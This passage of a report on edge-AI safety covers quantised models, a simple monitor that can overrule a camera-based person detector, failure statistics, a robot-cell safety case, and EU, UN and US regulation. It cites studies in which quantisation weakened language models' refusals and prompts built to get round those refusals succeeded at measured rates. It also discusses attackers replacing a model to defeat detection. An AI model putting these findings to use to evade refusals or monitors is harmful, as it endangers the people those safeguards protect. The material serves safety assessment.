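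The same model file can give different results on different processors. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) reports that two processors running the same 8-bit model agreed on all 1,000 test pictures when they used the same routine for whole-number arithmetic, but on only 958 to 965 when the routines differed. With 32-bit numbers, they always agreed. Converting a model for a particular chip can also break the code around it. *AIPC* (2026), on preparing models for Qualcomm chips, warns that conversion tools may rearrange the data so that the existing preprocessing no longer fits.

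Rane's remedy takes little effort. Before converting the model, the developer picks the 200 pictures on which the original came closest to choosing a different answer, then rejects or investigates any converted version that changes one of those answers. This flagged all 40 image-model versions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and none of the 27 that matched the original exactly. A camera maker could build such a set from pictures of people the detector only just found. A version that passes must still go through the staged entries, using the final unit.

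### Quantised language models

For language models, the property at risk may be the refusal of harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports an audit of 51 versions of six models, in which nine kept or improved their text quality while their refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, the model that researchers ran on a Raspberry Pi in the side-channel experiments.

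Quantisation can weaken refusals in one model and strengthen them in another. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three slightly larger models. When given the first words of a compliant answer, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful text in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get round its refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A different 4-bit format of about the same size changed neither model's behaviour.

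Random errors as large as the real rounding errors had almost no effect on average, so the specific pattern of rounding caused the shifts. Neither the number of bits nor a general quality score predicted the shifts. The maker of a talking robot therefore has to repeat its safety tests on the exact file it ships.

### A simple monitor that can overrule the AI

If nobody can prove that a complex model is safe enough, a designer can make the system's safety depend mainly on something simpler. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* advises designers of aircraft systems to plan for this from the start by keeping the number of interacting parts low enough to analyse.

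In the robot cell, the camera unit sends its "clear" signal to a monitor on separate hardware. The monitor passes the signal to the robot only if the result is on time, the picture is fresh and unobstructed, the model got its latest test picture right, and a second sensor detects nothing in the cell. Otherwise the robot stops. The robot moves only if both the camera unit and the monitor allow it, so a person goes undetected only if both miss them. However, the false stops of both parts add up. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one frame in a million would stop the robot 2.6 times a day. Its maker therefore has to measure false stops as well as misses, because a monitor that never let the robot move would have no misses.

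### How missed detections combine

Suppose the AI misses 1 in 1,000 entries and the second detector misses 1 in 100. Multiplying gives 1 in 100,000, but the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the AI has missed)

If the second detector is a motion detector that uses the same camera, whatever blinds one may blind the other. Assume that 1% of entries happen in low sunlight that shines into the lens:

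| | Normal light (99%) | Glare (1%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 0.05% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Motion detector misses | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Both miss | 0.00025% | 2.5% | 0.025% |

The pair misses about 1 entry in 4,000, 25 times the rate calculated by multiplication. Nearly all of these misses happen in glare. The true rate could be even higher, because the table's figures are based on the assumption that the two detectors fail independently within each type of light, and they may not.

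Separately developed versions of a program can still fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions, each written by different programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for all programmers, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using several versions brings some improvement, but the size of that improvement is still in dispute.

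Testing the pair directly has the same limit as before, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions that fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

A sensor that works on a different principle from the camera, such as a laser scanner that measures distance, would not fail because of glare in the camera. The two could still fail together if they share a power supply, a bracket that a forklift can hit, or a blind spot behind a stack of pallets.

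In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini point to another argument, for systems in which one part is simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Suppose that proofs and tests leave a 1% doubt about whether the monitor's logic contains any flaw. Any flaw was present before anyone entered the cell, so its existence cannot depend on how hard a particular entry is to detect. It is then reasonable to multiply that 1% by the AI's miss rate of 1 in 1,000, as long as the doubts about the two parts are unrelated. This argument covers only flaws in the logic, not sensing failures such as a monitor being unable to see through glare.

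### A short safety case for the cell

The manufacturer now replaces the motion detector with a laser scanner that has its own power supply and its own wire to the robot controller. The safety case begins with the claim that the robot fails to stop for a person at most once per million hours. This claim covers only this robot, in this cell, with people who are walking.

If workers enter twice an hour, both detectors may miss the same entry at most once in 2 million entries. They meet this limit if the AI misses at most 1 entry in 1,000 and the scanner misses at most 1 in 2,000 of the entries the AI misses.

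| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses at most 1 entry in 1,000 | 3,000 entries without a miss, using the shipped unit and the site's light and clothing | A software update or new work clothes |
| The scanner misses at most 1 in 2,000 of the people the AI misses | 6,000 entries without a miss, staged in conditions that defeat the AI | Dust or blind spots that affect both sensors |
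| The robot stops in time | Longest response measured at the brakes, and a separate time-out | Worn brakes or a faster robot |
| Any loss of signal stops the robot | Tests with each cable cut, the power off and the picture frozen | A worker who bridges the output with a wire |
| Tampering with the camera unit cannot disable the scanner | Separate keys, no shared network, and a failed break-in by hired outsiders | A shared password or a new method of attack |

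The second row requires the most care. Testing 6,000 ordinary entries would not work, because the AI would detect the person in nearly all of them. Waiting for 6,000 natural misses would take about six million entries. Staging the misses is much faster, but the results are valid only if the staged cases resemble real ones. If the manufacturer has 95% confidence in each of the first two claims, it can be sure of only 90% confidence that both are true.

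The AI's miss rate no longer applies once someone has tampered with the unit, because an attacker who replaces the model can make it miss every entry. If the scanner still misses 1 in 2,000 entries, the robot then fails to stop for someone about once in 1,000 hours. For tampering to add no more than one failure per million hours, units could operate in an altered state for at most 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year.

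Secure boot and a fingerprint check on the model, including its bias terms, make tampering harder. However, the manufacturer cannot use them to work out how often tampering will succeed, and no test can measure how often attackers will try. A scanner that can meet the safety target alone is a more convincing solution, because the safety case then holds even if an attacker fully controls the AI.

### Whether AI may perform the safety function itself

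With that solution, the safety argument does not depend on the AI. The AI can slow the robot early when someone approaches, which prevents many full stops, but conventional equipment enforces the limit. Some engineers want to limit AI to this role because every update to a model calls earlier tests into question, nobody can list the inputs it will get wrong, and an attacker with a copy of the model can search for those inputs. A scanner's job is much simpler, since it only has to detect that something is too close.

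The same simplicity is an argument for giving AI the safety function. A scanner cannot tell a worker from a trolley, so it stops the robot for both, and needless stops encourage people to bypass safeguards. Some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian on an ordinary road, also have no conventional alternative to AI. Littlewood and Strigini add that a new system should be compared with current practice. Their example is robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk.

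Much of the disagreement depends on the failure rate required of the function. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 units can collect in about four months. Demonstrating one per ten million hours takes about 3,400 device-years. In practice, only a fleet already in use can supply that much, so the people beside the first robots would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that when a requirement exceeds what anyone can demonstrate, the honest options are to accept limited confidence, to openly lower the requirement as a decision about acceptable risk, or not to deploy the system.

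Conventional protection is available for the robot cell, so there is little reason to do without it yet. It can also supply the missing evidence. Comparing the scanner's detections with the AI's helps to detect drift, and it also reveals people the AI missed, once someone has checked that the scanner was not detecting a trolley. A thousand cells, each with two entries an hour for 4,000 working hours a year, would provide eight million entries. If the software stayed unchanged all year and the AI missed nobody, this would support a miss rate below about 1 in 2.7 million without relying on the AI to protect anyone. The record would still omit anyone missed by both the scanner and the AI.

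## Evidence regulators require in industry, transport and medicine

A convincing safety case alone does not give the maker of the camera unit the right to sell it. The law also determines who else must examine the evidence and what the maker must do after the sale. In the EU, most machine makers check their own products, car makers need approval from a public authority, and makers of riskier medical devices need a certificate from an outside testing organisation.

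Laws usually state goals and leave the technical detail to standards, which committees of experts write. Standards are normally voluntary, but in the EU, authorities presume that a product built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

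From 20 January 2027, the robot cell will fall under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The manufacturer must assess the risks, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Normally nobody outside the company sees the file before the sale. The manufacturer must keep it for at least ten years and show it to the authorities on request, including the source code if they need it to check compliance.

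Several requirements address problems described in earlier sections. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", which fits a camera unit that withdraws its "clear" signal when something goes wrong. The machine must record any intervention in its software. It must also log each version of safety software installed after the sale, and this log must remain available for five years.

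A stricter procedure applies to products in Part A of the regulation's first annex. A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess them by examining one sample of the design, auditing the company's whole quality system or checking each unit. Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

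It is unclear whether this wording covers a camera unit with fixed weights. The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that even a pre-trained model may count if it shows adaptive behaviour in operation. One could equally argue that a model whose weights never change does not evolve. The official guide to the regulation should help, but its editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The machinery expert group approved the official guide's cybersecurity chapter on 5 November. The official guide will not be legally binding.

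Whether the camera unit counts as "self-evolving" may not affect whether its maker needs a notified body. If the unit is not "self-evolving", it still belongs in Part B, which lists devices that detect people. A maker can assess a Part B product without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. If no suitable standard exists for trained detectors, the maker needs a notified body either way.

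Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. But according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), products that fall under new cybersecurity or AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate for those parts.

After the sale, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also endangers people, the manufacturer must inform the authorities immediately. This duty depends on a suspected breach, so a manufacturer that considers its machine compliant need not report an accident under this duty. That may be one reason records of injuries from AI in factories are so poor.

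### Standards behind an industrial safety claim

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously, each level has a maximum rate λ of dangerous failures per hour. The 3/λ rule from the previous section gives the hours of failure-free testing needed to demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence.

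| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | On one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

IEC 61508 does not require manufacturers to run such tests. Instead, they calculate the failure rate due to random hardware faults and control design errors through prescribed methods, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). This works poorly for a trained detector, which can miss a person even when no component has worn out and the code contains no error that a reviewer could find. The standard's 2010 edition mentions AI only as a method of correcting faults, and does not recommend it at SIL 2 or above.

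ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, tries to bridge this gap by classifying an AI component by its role, which ranges from making safety decisions to having no influence on them, and by how far existing safety methods can deal with the technology. A camera unit that alone decides whether the robot stops has the most demanding role. If a laser scanner enforces the limit and the AI only slows the robot early, the AI's role is much less demanding. The report describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

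A separate family of standards, IEC 62443, covers attacks. It defines four security levels by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation, from accidental misuse to a well-funded specialist. The part on components sets requirements for tamper detection, roots of trust and checks at start-up. Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets Cybersecurity* points out that the two main standards for safe machine controls, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, have no corresponding security rules. Separate technical reports connect safety and security.

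EN 50742, a new European standard for the Machinery Regulation, is meant to stop outsiders from compromising a machine's safety functions, according to IBF Solutions, which says it does not cover general IT security. Its drafters planned to publish it in October 2026, three months before the regulation takes effect. Following the standard will give manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity only once the European Commission lists it.

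Government advice is more cautious about AI than these standards. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners published principles for AI in operational technology. The agencies recommend human oversight and a safe fallback, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The principles are mainly for plant operators and are not binding, but a factory could write them into its purchase contracts.

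### Road vehicles

Cars are exempt from the Machinery Regulation. In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a public authority must approve a vehicle model before it can be sold, a process called type approval. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Both have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

A vehicle manufacturer must first show that it has working processes for managing cyber risks and updates. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, audits these processes and issues certificates that last up to three years. The manufacturer then submits a risk assessment and test results for each vehicle type. After the sale, it must keep monitoring for attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year.

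Much of the safety evidence for road vehicles is based on three standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. It assigns each hazard a level from A to D, the strictest, or no special requirement, based on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur although nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but does not recognise a closed lane. Both leave large parts of a neural network's behaviour to the manufacturer's judgement. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, helps fill that gap with guidance on AI, from the choice of training data to monitoring on the road. None of the three sets a pass mark for detecting pedestrians.

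In the UN's work on automated driving, the manufacturer presents a safety case and reports on the system's performance in traffic, while assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a separate UN draft reference document on AI in vehicles, dated 23 April 2026, which describes risks at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use.

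Governments do not fully agree on whether AI needs its own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs's account of a UN meeting, Canada's expert preferred requirements that apply to any technology, while Britain's wanted regulators to consider AI's specific problems. Japan's expert raised concerns about what happens after deployment. France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. Freezing software makes the original test results easier to rely on, but the software must then be validated again after every improvement.

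The US has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify their own. The road safety agency can later investigate and require a recall. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Much of the evidence about Waymo's closed-lane problem therefore became public through recalls, when the cars were already carrying passengers.

Aviation is stricter than either system. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new type until the authority has certified its design, and changes to safety-critical software need approval too. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that a 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's main requirements into account in more areas of aviation law but keeps the existing authorities and approval procedures.

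### Medical devices

In the US, the FDA examines most higher-risk devices itself. Since 2023, section 524B of the main US law on food, drugs and devices has also required cybersecurity evidence for any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must submit:

- a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale, including how outsiders can report them
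- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure
- a list of the software components in the device, including open-source ones

The applicant must also provide regular updates for known flaws and faster ones for critical flaws. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks the required material. A heart monitor that normally works offline can fall under section 524B, because the FDA counts devices with a USB port or similar connector as able to connect to the internet.

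US law also lets a manufacturer get changes to a model approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their effect on benefits and risks. If a later version stays within the plan and passes the tests the plan sets out, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

The value of a plan depends on the test it contains. Suppose a plan requires 95% confidence that a heart monitor detects more than 95% of dangerous rhythms. In a test with 1,000 recordings of these rhythms, the new model would have to detect at least 962. Detecting 955 would not be enough, because a model whose true rate is 95% or slightly less could easily do that by chance. If the manufacturer reuses the same recordings for every version, it may also choose models that suit those recordings. A good plan therefore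 requires fresh data, as well as separate results for important groups of patients.

In the EU, which has no exact counterpart to the FDA, notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices, and most software that supports diagnosis or treatment needs their approval. The manufacturer submits technical documentation, a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring the device after the sale. EU device law also requires protection against unauthorised access.

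In December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming the EU's medical device regulations. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal but made some changes.

### Rules that apply across sectors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to another device or network. Manufacturers must design them securely and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some categories need an outside assessment. The Act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment because they have their own rules, but it covers industrial machinery. In July 2026 the Commission published practical guidance (EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber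 Resilience Act* (2026)), which it said would contribute to simplification and timely compliance (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks and training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the relevant product law requires an outside assessment. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of its first annex, including medical devices, but for those in Section B, including cars and aircraft, they apply only once the sector's own law adopts them.

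In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B and postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
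| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment and biometric identification |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in Section A products; AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation |

The delay happened because the standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, has since appeared, and the others are still in development.

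EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI safety functions in machines from now on. The Commission still has to add the AI requirements to it. Until the Commission lists suitable machinery standards, manufacturers may use those made for the AI Act, but this option currently offers them very little.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that only assists users or improves performance does not have a safety function. In the robot cell with the laser scanner, the AI only prevents needless stops, so it would probably fall outside the definition, but the same model would fall inside it if the manufacturer removed the scanner. The law therefore gives manufacturers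 a reason to keep the scanner, a design that is also easier to defend in a safety case.

Some provisions reduce duplication between EU laws. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where Section A product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. A machine covered by several EU laws needs only one declaration of conformity.

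### Reports after an accident or attack

Deadlines for reporting vary from hours to a year, partly because the rules concern different events.

| Rule | What the manufacturer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | A dangerous machine that breaks the rules | Immediately |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | First warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 |
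| UN Regulation 155 | Results of monitoring for attacks | At least once a year |
| US device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| EU device law | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days, with shorter limits for the worst cases |

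The AI Act requires makers of medical devices to report only incidents that violate fundamental rights. Medical device law covers other incidents, so makers will not have to report every injury twice.

If someone buys a camera unit and copies its model at home, that may not be a reportable event. The maker probably won't know about it, and even if it finds out, nobody has been hurt yet. The duty to report may begin only when attackers use what they learned against other units, by which time people near those units are already at risk.

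### One retrained model in three products

Suppose three manufacturers each retrain a model and want to send it to products already in use. The maker of the camera unit has added pictures of new winter workwear to its training data, a car maker has added examples of pedestrians at night, and the maker of a heart monitor has added recordings from older patients.

The camera maker first has to decide whether the new model changes the design that the notified body examined. If the change could affect compliance, the notified body has to approve it. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" becomes legally responsible as the manufacturer. This covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a planned update does not count, even if the new model is worse. The maker would then have to find the problem through its own tests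 and correct any units that no longer meet the safety requirements.

A factory that retrains the model itself takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment, if its version increases the risk so much that the cell needs a new protective device and changes to the safety controls. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules during a machine's learning phase if they could create a hazard. This makes it hard to justify a safety detector that keeps learning on the factory floor.

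UN Regulation 156 requires a car manufacturer updating an AI model to record the software version, check which vehicles can take the update and determine whether the new model affects anything covered by the type approval. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the manufacturer releases the update. The manufacturer must tell drivers about the change, and the car must return to a working version or a safe state if installation fails. In the US, the manufacturer could release the model without prior approval, but a dangerous defect could lead to a recall.

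The heart monitor's maker can release the model in the US at once if an approved change plan covers it. Otherwise, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. In the EU, the notified body has to approve significant changes. The AI Act has a provision similar to the US plans. It does not count a change as a substantial modification if the maker described the change and had it assessed at the start.

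Under the Omnibus, a type of device first sold before 2 August 2028, such as the heart monitor, can remain on sale without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date. Retraining the model might count as such a change, so a manufacturer could save money by keeping an older, less accurate model. The rule spares companies from recertifying unchanged products, but an unchanged design is not necessarily safer if the model suffers from drift.

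None of these procedures covers how quickly the new model reaches the devices. A three-month approval adds to the wait for a technician's visit. For a security fix, that delay can be more dangerous than the change itself, so manufacturers should keep small security fixes separate from new models wherever possible.

### How the rules deal with four weaknesses of edge devices

The next table shows whether the rules cover four problems that matter more outside a data centre. "Named" means the problem or a close equivalent appears in the rule. "Implied" means a general duty covers it.

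| Rule | Captured device | Stolen model | Long periods offline | Late results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | Implied | Absent | Implied | Named |
| IEC 62443 | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Named | Named | Implied | Absent |
| US section 524B | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
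| EU device law | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| AI Act | Implied | Named | Absent | Implied |

UN Regulation 155 is the most specific law on attackers with physical access. Its list of threats includes tampering with a vehicle's electronics and extracting proprietary software, which would include a driving model. The AI Act mentions both inputs designed to make a model err and "confidentiality attacks" on AI systems. The Machinery Regulation protects software against corruption but not against copying. Theft of a person detector can endanger people as well as harm the manufacturer, so a careful maker should treat copying as part of a foreseeable attack.

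The rules are weakest on offline use. The Machinery Regulation requires that a failed connection in wireless control not create a hazard, and UN Regulation 156 covers interrupted updates. Neither limits how long a device may run with an outdated key list or without a security fix. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide fixes, but a device that stays offline cannot download them.

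The safety standards cover timing in detail, but the security laws cover little of it. IEC 61508 requires designers to specify response times, and ISO 26262 defines how long a fault in a car can last before it becomes dangerous. Security measures also take time, so the final timing test has to include them.

### Manufacturers' objections

The machinery industry's main complaint is that two sets of cybersecurity requirements take effect at different times. The Machinery Regulation's requirements apply from January 2027 and the Cyber Resilience Act's from December 2027, so a manufacturer may have to redesign and document the same product twice within eleven months. The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine tool makers' association CECIMO, asks for a single date in December 2027. It also argues that the requirements are unclear, the standards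 are late and the burden is heaviest for small firms.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports an industry estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million per product platform, with up to €5 million extra for certain manufacturers. A €1 million cost is €10 a unit for a company that sells 100,000 cameras and €1,000 a unit for one that sells 1,000, so the complaint about small firms is plausible. But these are the industry's own figures, and they include work that a shared date would not remove. CEMA's copy of the position paper, *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), describes 70% of the costs as generic and unavoidable.

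The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that the danger of remote access to machines was already known and that companies that had not prepared since the rules were announced would not prepare if given more time. It also rejected the industry's earlier request to postpone outside assessment of AI safety functions by at least two years, which the industry dropped in its revised paper. In April 2026 the European Commission told the expert group that it did not foresee a delay to the cybersecurity requirements, and the July amendment left their date unchanged.

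Medical companies also complain about overlapping rules. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports on a conference panel that wanted a simpler EU framework for AI in healthcare. Machinery no longer has to comply with the AI Act and its own sector's law in parallel, but medical devices still do under current law.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real, and that Brussels mainly delayed excessive demands on high-risk systems instead of removing them. Moving machinery to another section is more than cosmetic, since it changes which law a manufacturer works with. Her description fits medical devices better, because most of the requirements remain and only take effect later.

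### Objections from workers and enforcement

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault. They warn that safeguards for such machines will remain unsettled until August 2028, and that standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

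Moving machinery out of Section A leaves a shorter gap than it seems, because under the postponed timetable the AI Act's requirements would not have applied to machinery until August 2028 anyway. The move also creates a risk that the Commission will write the new requirements late or make them weaker. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on safe control systems and outside assessment will apply from January 2027.

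The Machinery Regulation requires a record of safety-related decisions, kept for one year, but only for software-based safety systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. A forklift whose AI model has fixed weights might not need one. The record's sole legal purpose is to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see it, so they could have to depend on the manufacturer for evidence, as the victims of the Key Largo crash did.

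Self-assessment has a related weakness, because the company that benefits from the sale also judges the evidence. It costs little and works reasonably well for a familiar machine with a detailed standard, since an inspector can repeat the measurements later. For a trained detector, the maker also chooses the test pictures, and an inspector who receives only a pass rate cannot tell whether those pictures were representative. Outside assessment reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the manufacturer still pays the notified body and usually supplies the data. The Digital Omnibus also cites delays in setting up the assessment system as one reason for postponing the AI Act.

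Self-assessment therefore relies on authorities to check products after the sale, and the Commission considers this system inadequate. At the same April meeting, it said that authorities lack resources and that outdated rules fail to keep non-compliant products off the market. It planned to propose a reform in the third quarter of 2026. The meeting also discussed a study of machine accidents, which relied on inconsistent national data with limited detail. Participants wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident. Without that information, authorities cannot easily direct their few inspectors to the most dangerous products.
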